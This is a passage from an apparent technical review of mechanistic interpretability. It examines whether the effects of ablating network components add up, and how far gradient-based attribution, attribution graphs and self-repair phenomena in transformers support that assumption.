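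Shah and colleagues examined the second possibility by fitting two sets of scores for the ImageNet ResNet-50, one at 5% ablation and one at 10%, and testing both over a range of fractions. The 5% scores were better at predicting small ablations, and the 10% scores were better for large ones. If the sets had differed only in sampling noise, the noisier one would have done worse at every fraction. The best score for a component must therefore depend on the fraction ablated. Redundancy among the filters would produce this pattern.

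Prediction accuracy depends on more than how closely the fraction ablated in testing matches the fraction used for fitting. COAR fitted GPT-2's scores with 2.5% of components ablated, but they predicted best at 1%, presumably because smaller ablations leave less room for interaction.

The strength of each ablation matters as well as the number of components. When Shah and colleagues halved the activations of the chosen ResNet-18 filters instead of zeroing their weights, the correlation stayed above 0.75 for most fractions between 1% and 40%. Halving 40% of the filters affects many of them, but changes each one less than zeroing would, so this result fits the argument that the effects of small changes add. The scores from halving also predicted the effects of zeroing, which suggests the two interventions move the margin in similar directions.

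### What equal-sized random sets leave untested

Every example in a COAR regression has the same number of ablated components, so the data determine only the differences between scores, not their overall level. Adding 1 to every score and subtracting the number of intact components from the constant leaves every prediction at that ablation fraction unchanged. The difference between two components' scores is the average change in the margin when the first is intact and the second is ablated, rather than the reverse. The overall level, and therefore the sign of any individual score, depends on which of the equally good fits the solver returns.

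Predictions for a different fraction then shift by an amount that the data didn't constrain. This shift doesn't affect the correlation, because it is the same for all the sets being compared. The correlation of 0.70 for ResNet-18 at 12.5% shows that the scores can separate the more harmful 12.5% ablations from the milder ones. Showing that they can also predict how much worse a 12.5% ablation is than a 10% one would require fitting them to sets of several sizes and reporting the absolute error.

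Random sampling also limits which sets the test can include. A random 5% of GPT-2's weight vectors contains a small share of the vectors in nearly every attention head. Ablating one whole head would require drawing dozens of particular vectors at once, which almost never happens. High correlations at this level are therefore compatible with strong interactions between heads, including those from backup heads.

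Shah and colleagues kept the fractions low so that the ablated networks would still resemble the original. They found that zeroing 15% of components significantly lowered the accuracy of their ResNets but not of their vision transformer, an image classifier built from attention layers. The same percentage can therefore be a much more severe ablation for one architecture than for another.

### Partial successors on larger language models

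Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, came closest to repeating the regression on a larger language model. They randomly zeroed about half of the 96 attention heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scaled up the rest to compensate. They did this 5,000 times, each time recording accuracy on 120 multiple-choice history questions. They then fitted an additive model and a model with interactions, and used each to choose which heads to keep.

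On the held-out questions, the interaction model's choices gave higher accuracy than the additive model's at all three pruning levels tested, in early, middle and late layers. Interactions also accounted for a larger share of the fitted variation in deeper layers, particularly those between heads of the same layer. The additive model had therefore missed interactions that mattered for choosing heads. But Butler and colleagues judged the head models by accuracy after pruning, so their result can't be compared directly with Phi-2's correlation of 0.66.

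Two other recent papers test component scores, but not whether their sums predict the effect of joint ablation. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) computes scores for Pythia language models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Within each layer, the scores had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 with the effects of cutting off components one at a time. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) ranks the heads and neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and removes them from the top down, which tests only the order of the scores. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, is the largest language model in this group for which researchers have compared summed scores with unseen joint ablations.

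### Random removals and chosen removals

An additive model can remain accurate as performance falls. If every removal lowers performance by the same amount, the sum predicts even a total collapse perfectly. The shape of the decline is still informative, because an additive model predicts that removing random sets of components will lower performance in proportion to the size of the set.

*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy declined gradually as its experiments zeroed more randomly chosen heads. Zeroing a few heads with extreme SHAP values, which are additive importance scores derived from game theory, improved accuracy. When more of these heads were zeroed, accuracy collapsed rapidly, at a point that varied between tasks.

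Even in very small sets, ablating chosen heads can reduce performance much more than ablating random ones. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing the five of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads that were most important for GSM8K reduced performance on that test by about 41%. Zeroing five random heads reduced it by about 6%. Replacing the five important heads with their mean outputs still reduced performance by 36%, so using zero as the replacement value explains little of the gap.

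Ablating random heads can do substantial damage. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating between 8 and 64 heads sharply reduced Mistral's accuracy, even when the heads had no identified role in the task. Qwen3 lost far more accuracy when heads with an identified role were ablated than when random controls were.

A single head can affect accuracy so much that additivity becomes impossible. In a preliminary test on a 7-billion-parameter model, *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) found that ablating one head lowered GSM8K accuracy from 68.8% to 1.4%. Ablating another head alone, one of three early heads drawn at random, lowered accuracy by 45.4 points. These losses sum to 112.8 points, but accuracy can fall by at most 68.8, so the joint effect must be smaller than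 the sum. This limit applies even if the model simply stopped producing answers in the expected format, a possibility that keeps the paper from drawing any conclusion about reasoning from these ablations.

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking up to 1,000 attention neurons, even those its importance score ranked highest, only mildly increased perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token). But masking a handful of critical neurons elsewhere in the same models could cause collapse.

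The most extreme contrasts between targeted and random pruning come from mixture-of-experts models, which replace MLP layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for experts that produce extremely large activations. Pruning three such experts from the 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B raised perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86, while random pruning gave 8.71. In DeepSeek-R1, pruning ten such experts out of 15,677 reduced the average score on five reasoning benchmarks from 75.6 to 1.8, while random pruning left it at 75.5.

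A random draw of three experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B includes one of the critical three only about once in 680 draws, so a test on random sets of that size would almost always miss them. The effects of the three may still add, since an additive model could give each of them a very large score. Checking this would require pruning them separately and together. There is reason to expect an interaction, however, because the three are in consecutive layers and amplify the same activations in turn.

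### Removing a token's experts one after another

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed experts from OLMoE, a 16-layer model whose router sends each token to 8 of 64 experts per layer. At one layer and one token position at a time, they removed the active expert with the highest routing weight, then the top two, and so on up to seven of the eight. After each step they measured the increase in next-token loss, in nats. An increase of 0.69 nats halves the probability that the model gives to the right token.

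At the five layers tested among the first ten, removing seven experts raised the mean loss by 0.020 to 0.083 nats. At the last layer, removing one expert raised it by 0.082 nats, three by 0.214, five by 0.354 and seven by 0.431. The mean rises steadily there, although Engmann and colleagues call this a redundancy cliff.

The damage also varies widely between positions, which the mean doesn't show. With seven of the eight experts removed at the last layer, the median increase in loss was under 0.02 nats, while the 95th percentile was about 2.6. One expert was almost as good as eight at most positions, but at one position in twenty the probability of the right token fell by a factor of about 14 or more. A model that predicts the mean accurately would overestimate the damage at most positions and greatly underestimate it at the few where the other experts matter.

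The last-layer figures don't establish sub-additivity, because without the individual effects of the experts removed later, there is no sum to compare with the joint effect. The joint increase of 0.431 nats is less than seven times the first increase, or 0.574 nats, but the later experts had lower routing weights and might have had smaller effects on their own. The intervention is also smaller than "seven of eight experts" suggests, since every other layer and token position kept all its experts.

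The rest of the audit tested whether four routing statistics that pruning methods use as importance scores, such as how often the router selects an expert, predict which of a token's active experts would do more damage if removed. Across three models and five layers in each, none of the 60 comparisons showed a reliable effect, although with 200 token positions per comparison the test could have missed weak ones. Engmann and colleagues conclude that pruning by these statistics works because the early layers are so redundant that removing almost any expert there is harmless. Successful pruning is therefore weak evidence that the statistics measure an expert's importance.

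### Gradual margins and sudden collapses

Some studies remove far more than 15% of a network, but many of them also retrain it. Pesce and He (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, fine-tuned the network as they pruned and removed up to 98% of connections with minimal loss before accuracy dropped sharply. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, kept a random 20% of the neurons in a ResNet-50's second-to-last layer and came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they trained a new linear classifier on those neurons. Retraining can compensate for the removed parts, whereas an additive model of ablation describes a network whose remaining weights stay fixed.

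Layer pruning without retraining provides clearer evidence of abrupt decline. In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed layers from Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B and Qwen3-4B one at a time, always choosing the layer that least changed the vector passing through it. In all three models, accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed fairly stable and then collapsed.

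How much pruning a model tolerated before collapsing depended on the layer at which the correct answer first scored higher than the alternatives. In Qwen3-4B this was layer 30 of 36, with few layers left after it, and the model collapsed early. In the two Llama models it was around layer 18 or 19 of 32, and they tolerated much more pruning. Across models and tasks, the later this layer came, the less pruning the model tolerated (r = −0.96). Shi and colleagues argue that removing layers after this point only weakens a decision the network has already reached, whereas removing earlier layers prevents it from reaching that decision.

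Adding up single-layer losses can fail to predict the joint loss well before this collapse. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Llama3-8B scored 81.7% without layer 18, 82.7% without layer 19, and 65.7% without both. The single losses would add up to the joint loss only if the intact model scored 98.6%, which is implausibly far above the single-layer results. The joint loss on this test is therefore super-additive, meaning it is larger than the sum of the single losses. On PIQA and BoolQ, where each question has only two options, accuracy varied by less than five points across all the single and paired removals that Shi and colleagues tried around these layers.

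Accuracy can fall suddenly even when the network's logits change gradually. It depends only on whether the right option has the highest logit, so it can stay level while that option's margin over the others shrinks, then drop when many margins cross zero together. Shi and colleagues also tracked the average margin, which in Llama3-8B and Qwen3-4B fell steadily as they removed layers, then turned negative and stayed there. An additive model of the margin could in principle predict such a decline, even where an additive model of accuracy would miss the collapse.

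## What goes wrong with gradient shortcuts to component scores?

COAR runs a network tens of thousands of times to score its components on a single input. Measuring each component's effect directly takes one run per component, which is also impractical when the components are small and therefore numerous. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on a 1,024-token prompt. Researchers therefore often estimate these effects from gradients, which takes only a few passes through the network.

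Adding up these estimates can go wrong in two ways. If $\hat D(i)$ is the estimated single effect of part $i$ and $D(i)$ is the true one, the error for a set $A$ is

$$D(A) - \sum_{i \in A}\hat D(i) = \Big[D(A) - \sum_{i \in A} D(i)\Big] + \sum_{i \in A}\Big[D(i) - \hat D(i)\Big]$$

The first bracket contains the interactions, which remain even if each individual effect is measured exactly. COAR's leave-one-out baseline has only this error. The last sum is the estimation error, which can occur even when only one component changes. The two errors can have opposite signs, so bad estimates sometimes make an additive model look better than it is.

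### A gradient times a change in activation

Attribution patching estimates the result of activation patching. Let $a$ be a component's activation on the clean prompt and $a'$ its activation on the corrupted one. Let $M(a)$ be the output measure as a function of that activation, with all later layers free to respond. Activation patching measures $M(a') - M(a)$. A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean activation gives the estimate

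$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a'-a)\cdot\nabla M(a)$$

The dot product multiplies the change in each entry of the activation by the gradient for that entry and adds the results. One backward pass gives the gradients for all components, so the method needs two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many components there are. Setting $a'$ to zero or to an average estimates the effect of zero or mean ablation instead.

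The estimate leaves out the curvature of $M$ along the patch. *When Attribution Patching Lies* measured the resulting error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, this error was between 7% and 69%. Each test patched one component at a time, so none of the error came from interactions. On the Mary-and-John task, one GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

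Adding the second-order term of the expansion often helps. It cut the error from 7.4% to 0.6% for Gemma-2-2B on a task about comparing numbers. But for Pythia-410M on the Mary-and-John task, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the patch was too large for a second-order expansion. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps brought the error to 18%. On factual recall, errors stayed between 32% and 64% even with five steps. This is puzzling, because the gradients along the path must add up to the true effect once the steps are fine enough. Either five steps were too few, or curvature wasn't the only problem.

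Errors in estimated component scores may not cancel when the scores are added. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that on a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. If attribution patching underestimates 50 components by 0.02 each, their sum is off by 1. The errors also recur across prompts, which makes them partly correctable. Corrections learned from a few measured prompts reduced the error in components' average effects on factual completion by 75–79%. Zhang, Zheng and Wang warn, however, that accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee an accurate account of what happens when several are changed together.

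### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues identify two ways in which attribution patching gives a low score to a component that matters. The first occurs in attention. A head computes an attention score for each token it could attend to, and softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to 1. When one token's attention score is far above the rest, its weight is close to 1 and barely responds to small changes in the score, so the gradient is near zero. A patch that lowers that score a lot can still move nearly all the attention to other tokens.

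With two tokens, the first token's weight is the sigmoid of the gap between the two scores. The table compares the true change in this weight with gradient estimates made at either end of the patch:

| Score gap, clean to corrupted | True change in weight | Estimate from clean gradient | Estimate from corrupted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | −0.231 | −0.197 | −0.250 |
| 6 to −2 | −0.878 | −0.020 | −0.840 |
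| 6 to −6 | −0.995 | −0.030 | −0.030 |

In the second row, the clean gradient underestimates the change by a factor of 44, while the corrupted gradient is nearly right. In the third row, both ends are saturated and both estimates fail.

AtP\*, Kramár and colleagues' improved method, recomputes the softmax instead of approximating it. For a patched query or key (the vectors whose dot products give the attention scores), it calculates the new attention weights exactly, then multiplies the change in weights by the gradient of the output with respect to them. In the second row of the table, it would use the true change of −0.878. Only the later layers remain approximate. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt about a city and its country, this fix accounted for most of AtP\*'s improvement in ranking attention components.

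Another remedy is to average gradients along the path between the two inputs, so that the estimate doesn't depend on a single point where the gradient may be close to zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a version of this for edge attribution patching, which scores connections between components. Using a single gradient takes less compute but can fail badly. In preliminary tests on how language models balance parentheses, *Failure by Interference* (2025) found that fast approximations such as edge attribution patching didn't find circuits that accounted reasonably well for the model's behaviour, and used full activation patching instead.

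### Cancelling paths

The second kind of false negative occurs when a component affects the output through two paths whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose that patching a head changes the logit difference by −1.00 directly and by +0.90 through a later layer, for a total of −0.10. If the gradient estimates the direct effect correctly but overestimates the indirect one by 10%, the estimated total is −1.00 + 0.99 = −0.01, a tenth of the true effect.

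AtP\* counters this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. The score is the sum of the absolute values of the resulting estimates, divided by the number of layers minus one. In a 24-layer network where the whole indirect path runs through one layer, blocking that layer gives −1.00, blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other 22 gives −0.01. The score is then (1.00 + 0 + 0.22)/23 = 0.053, about five times the original estimate.

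That is enough to move the head up the ranking, but 0.053 isn't an estimate of the head's effect, and taking absolute values has removed the effect's sign. GradDrop scores are therefore unsuitable for an additive model, which needs the size and sign of each effect. Kramár and colleagues tested only how well AtP\* ranks components, because they assumed that researchers would measure the top-ranked ones directly. At ranking, plain attribution patching beat the other fast methods they tried, and AtP\* did better still.

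AtP\* can still miss important components, so Kramár and colleagues also propose a check that patches random subsets of the components AtP\* ranked low and uses the results to put a statistical upper limit on the size of any missed effect. Estimation error is separate from interaction in principle, but this check for it assumes that interactions are small enough for effects within each subset to approximately add.

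### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic replace some of the network's nonlinearities and hold others fixed, instead of approximating them. They trained transcoders, which use many units called features to reproduce the output of MLP layers from those layers' input. Only a few features are active on any token, and many of the features correspond to a recognisable concept. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

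For a given prompt, the researchers replace the MLP layers with the transcoder. They also freeze each head's attention weights and the denominators in the normalisation steps at the values they had on that prompt. Everything between one feature's output and another's input is then linear, so a source feature with activation $a_s$ contributes $a_s w_{s \to t}$ to the input of feature $t$, where $w_{s \to t}$ is a fixed weight. The total input is the sum

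$$h_t = \sum_s a_s w_{s \to t}$$

An attribution graph represents these contributions as edges. They add exactly at the input of the next feature, but effects that pass through several features may not add, because each feature outputs zero below a threshold.

Freezing attention also leaves an attribution graph without edges for effects that work by redirecting attention, whereas AtP\* recalculates where a head attends after a patch. When Claude 3.5 Haiku reads a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", it correctly continues with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" token but doesn't show why the model attended there.

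### How far the linear account holds

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by perturbing features in the original model. They point out that these experiments are almost certain to confirm a direct edge when attention is frozen, because the graph and the experiment both apply the same linear map. Tests of effects that pass through other features are more informative.

In one test on 20 prompts, every feature in the graph was ablated and the relative change in the features downstream was measured. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. The graph is therefore useful for finding which features affect which others. But the comparison used absolute values and ranks, so it couldn't detect predictions with the wrong sign or scale.

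A stricter test applied matching perturbations to the original model and to the local replacement model, the frozen version behind the graph, and compared how their internal activations changed. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two changes was about 0.8, and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded over further layers. The predicted direction of the change gradually became less accurate, while its predicted size could become catastrophically wrong, especially with larger transcoders. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation caused the errors in size. They froze attention in both models, so the test didn't measure error from attention shifting in response to the perturbation.

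The linear approximation is therefore fairly good one layer after a change but poor many layers later. This limits predictions of even a single perturbation's effect, before the effects of several are added together.

### What the error nodes contain

The transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLP outputs perfectly. Its largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. To make the replacement model match the original on the chosen prompt, the researchers add back the difference between each MLP layer's true output and its reconstruction. In the graph, these differences appear as error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones.

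An error node contains the part of the MLP layer's output that the transcoder missed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that these terms are specific to the input, so the graph matches the model exactly only on that input. If someone perturbs an earlier feature, the real MLP layer responds as a whole, but the error node stays constant. An exact match on the original prompt is therefore no evidence that the graph will predict the effect of an intervention.

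Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring the share of input to the important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. One example graph scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source implementation, reports about 0.8 and 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

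These scores can fall sharply on unusual inputs or after changes to the model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a single fact in a model's weights and kept using the original transcoder. On prompts about that fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, while completeness, the more lenient score, fell by only about 0.06.

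Even the part of the output that a transcoder reproduces may come from a different computation than the original model's. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the first derivatives of transcoders with those of the MLP layers they replace. The match came mainly from features that closely resembled individual neurons. These features supplied over half of all feature activations in late layers. The other features varied more between training runs and matched the derivatives poorly. A transcoder can therefore produce roughly the right output on a prompt but respond incorrectly to small changes in its input.

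Later methods address some of these gaps. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits through the model's own neurons, so it doesn't need a trained replacement. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, now offers graphs that use a method from the research group OpenMOSS to replace attention as well as MLP layers.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) breaks attention scores into sums over pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. The sum is exact before the softmax, but each term is a product of two activations, so the effect of changing both features isn't the sum of the effects of changing each alone. The method also doesn't explain how tokens compete for attention in the softmax. Because it uses a different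 kind of feature, effects through MLP layers are no longer linear.

### Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* compares gradient scores with ablation in networks small enough to test every component. Each network had 20 components, with four heads and one MLP layer in each of its four layers. The networks were trained to reverse or sort sequences of three to seven integers, then tested on sequences of eight to eleven. There were nine usable training runs for reversal and ten for sorting.

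The gradient score was the average size of the loss gradient with respect to a component's weights. It measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in those weights, which is a common guide for pruning. Unlike attribution patching, it doesn't multiply the gradient by a change in activation. The study compared the score's ranking of components with the drop in accuracy from replacing each component with its mean output.

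The rank correlation between gradient and ablation rankings averaged 0.72 on reversal and 0.27 on sorting. One sorting run had a correlation of −0.18, but neither task showed an inverted ranking on average. Some individual components still ranked much higher by one method than by the other. "Hidden Heroes" ranked at least six places higher by ablation, and "Gradient Bloats" at least six places higher by gradient. On reversal, ablating two Heroes lowered accuracy by 36.4 points, while ablating two Bloats lowered it by 10.1. Some of this gap is built in, since the study used the ablation results to define the two groups.

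On sorting, the order reversed, with a loss of 13.9 points from ablating two Heroes and 25.4 from ablating two Bloats. The networks lost 3.1 points for each Bloat ablated alone, but 43.8 when Bloats were ablated together. The ten sorting networks had 35 Bloats among their heads, or 3.5 per network. If the joint ablations covered all of these, the individual losses sum to about 11 points, about a quarter of the joint loss.

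The results varied widely between training runs. In one network, ablating the Bloats together lowered accuracy by 14 points, while ablating them individually lowered it by 9 on average, so the effects of two or more Bloats were sub-additive. In another, ablating them individually raised accuracy by half a point on average, but ablating them together removed all 73 points.

The study concludes that gradients overvalue the Bloats, which is true if single ablation is the standard. But the joint ablations show that these components mattered a great deal as a group, so the single ablations were also misleading on sorting. A disagreement between a gradient score and a single ablation doesn't show which better predicts the effect of removing many components.

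### Does the kind of ablation matter?

In these small networks, using zero ablation instead of mean ablation changed the comparison little. With zero ablation, the correlations were 0.73 on reversal and 0.34 on sorting. This is only indirect evidence that the two ablation methods rank components similarly, because two different rankings can have the same correlation with a third.

Effect sizes are much less stable. In Li and Janson's tests on GPT-2, most of a typical component's measured importance came from the replacement value. Ameisen and colleagues cite a finding by Miller and co-authors that scores for how well a whole circuit accounts for a model's behaviour are also highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method. A ranking may carry over from one kind of ablation to another, but an additive model needs effect sizes, which should come from the kind of ablation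 it has to predict.

The gradient error occurs under several kinds of ablation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* tried random-token corruption, resampling and zero ablation on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-1B. Correcting for curvature generally removed about 78–90% of the error, regardless of the method. The main exception was a Pythia-1B run with unusually large changes in activation, where the correction removed only 12%. The size of the activation change may therefore matter more for gradient estimates than the type of replacement.

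### Which error comes first?

Estimation error can appear with a single component, while interaction needs at least two. As the changes get larger, however, both errors begin with second-order terms. Suppose that $m$ components each change by $\delta$, and that every second derivative, for one component or for a pair, equals $c$. To second order, the two errors are

$$\text{estimation: } \frac{m}{2}\,c\,\delta^2 \qquad\qquad \text{interaction: } \frac{m(m-1)}{2}\,c\,\delta^2$$

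If all second derivatives are equal and every component changes by the same amount, the second-order error from interactions equals the error from the components' own curvature when there are two components, and is nine times as large when there are ten. Real second derivatives vary in size and sign, so interactions could become the larger source of error much later or not at all.

In Erramilli's small transformer, estimation error came first, since rescaling the gradient-based scores was enough to restore the fit.

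When parts are redundant, additivity fails before the gradient estimates do. If either of two parts is enough on its own, the gradients and the true single effects are all zero, so the estimates are exact and all of the error comes from the interaction between the parts. Replacing the gradient estimates with measured single effects would not reduce this error, although it would remove the error caused by a saturated softmax.

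## How do networks compensate when a component is removed?

Removing a single component can have little effect because the component does little, or because the rest of the network makes up for its loss. In the redundant pairs described so far, the second component was already working and did not change when the first was removed. In trained transformers, however, later components often change their output after an ablation, which offsets some of the damage. Researchers call this self-repair and first found it in GPT-2 small, on the Mary-and-John task.

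### Seven groups of heads

The task is usually called indirect object identification (IOI). In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. Wang and colleagues describe how to solve the task in three steps, which are to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They traced this procedure to 26 attention heads in seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

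| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce a similar signal, using the previous-token heads' output |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the last word and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
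| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 (like name movers); 10.2 and 11.9 (copy both names); 9.7 and 11.2 (attend to "John") | Contribute little until someone ablates the name movers |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, which replaces a head's activation along chosen paths only. This separates the head's direct influence on the logits from its influence on other heads. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names. They first patched the paths that lead straight to the logits and found the name movers and the negative name movers. They then patched the paths into the name movers, found the S-inhibition heads, and continued this way back to the early layers.

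Some effects in this circuit do add up. The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues kept or inverted the position signal, and kept, randomised or inverted the name signal. Let $s_{\text{pos}}$ be 1 for an intact position signal and −1 for an inverted one, and let $s_{\text{name}}$ work the same way, with 0 for a random name. The logit difference was then roughly

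$$2.31\,s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{name}}$$

with an average error of 7% of the intact value. The sum held even though the interventions moved the logit difference all the way from 3.55 to −3.16.

When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching in the ablated network and found that heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. They labelled eight of these as backup name movers. Four resemble ordinary name movers, two copy both names about equally, and two attend mainly to "John". Both negative name movers also pushed less strongly against "Mary", and head 10.7 even began to help. The logit difference therefore fell only slightly because some heads contributed more and others subtracted less.

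### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the logit of the model's most likely next token.

McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit through the residual stream, with everything else held at its normal value. The total effect is how much ablating the layer changes the logit when later layers are free to respond, which is the same as the single effect in earlier sections. The two are equal if no later layer responds, but the total effect should be larger if later layers depend on the missing output, because the ablation disrupts them too. For most prompts and layers,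 however, they found that the direct effect was larger.

McGrath and colleagues compared every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred token before and after ablating a layer. In their main example, they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more to that logit. The contributions of most other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the preferred token's logit, and lower it less after an ablation.

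In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The Hydra effect was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where compensation was large and a linear fit against the direct effect explained 92% of its variance. Nearly all of the compensation in this case came from MLP layers suppressing the token less, with little sign of another attention layer taking over.

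### Single heads on ordinary text

Both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one attention head at a time on a million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of general text. They used resample ablation and measured

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

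where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct next token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose that a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit. Ablating it should lower the logit by 0.5 if nothing else responds. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in later layers of all seven models they tested: three Pythia models, three sizes of GPT-2, and Llama-7B. In early layers, ablating a head often lowered the logit by more than the head's direct effect, because it also damaged later components that used the head's output. Where self-repair occurred, it was incomplete on average, so the logit still fell.

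Self-repair also varies widely between tokens around these averages. In Pythia-410M, the network could compensate very little for ablating a head on one token and overcompensate on another, so that ablating the same head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the direct effect barely predicted how much the logit would change. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. Their measure covers only heads that write towards the correct token, so it provides little evidence about heads that mainly supply information to other heads.

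### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Some self-repair involves no other head or neuron. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length. An ablated head no longer contributes to the stream. If its output pointed in roughly the same direction as the rest, the stream becomes shorter, $S$ falls to a smaller value $S'$, and the division enlarges everything that remains. When nothing else responds, Rushing and Nanda show that

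$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

For example, a head might supply 0.5 of a token's logit of 10. If ablating the head shortens the stream so that $S/S' = 1.02$, the first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in scale hides 38% of the head's direct effect because it acts on the whole logit, and the head supplied only a twentieth of that. The rescaling restores none of the head's information and only makes the network more confident in what its other components already predicted.

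Rushing and Nanda checked whether the LayerNorm scale rose or fell when they ablated one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The scale fell on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero ablation can shrink the residual stream so much that the correct logit rises, even though the head's direct effect was to increase that logit.

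In their summary, Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this rescaling. However, they measured rescaling as a share of the head's direct effect, not of the repair, and the result depends on how they handled extreme values. They capped each token's share between 0 and 100% because uncapped averages were meaningless. They warn that the 30% could partly reflect rescaling exceeding the whole direct effect on 30% of tokens. Setting negative shares to zero also raises the average. The figure supports the claim that rescaling matters, but it is not a precise estimate of its size.

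Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found a smaller contribution from rescaling in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. They replaced a neuron's activation with its value on an opposite prompt, which need not reduce the norm of the residual stream. The two results are compatible because the amount of rescaling depends on the ablation method.

### Components that suppress less

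Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Ablating the head removes the 1 and also stops the neuron from subtracting 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call the neuron's normal behaviour erasure, and they call the loss of that behaviour after an ablation anti-erasure.

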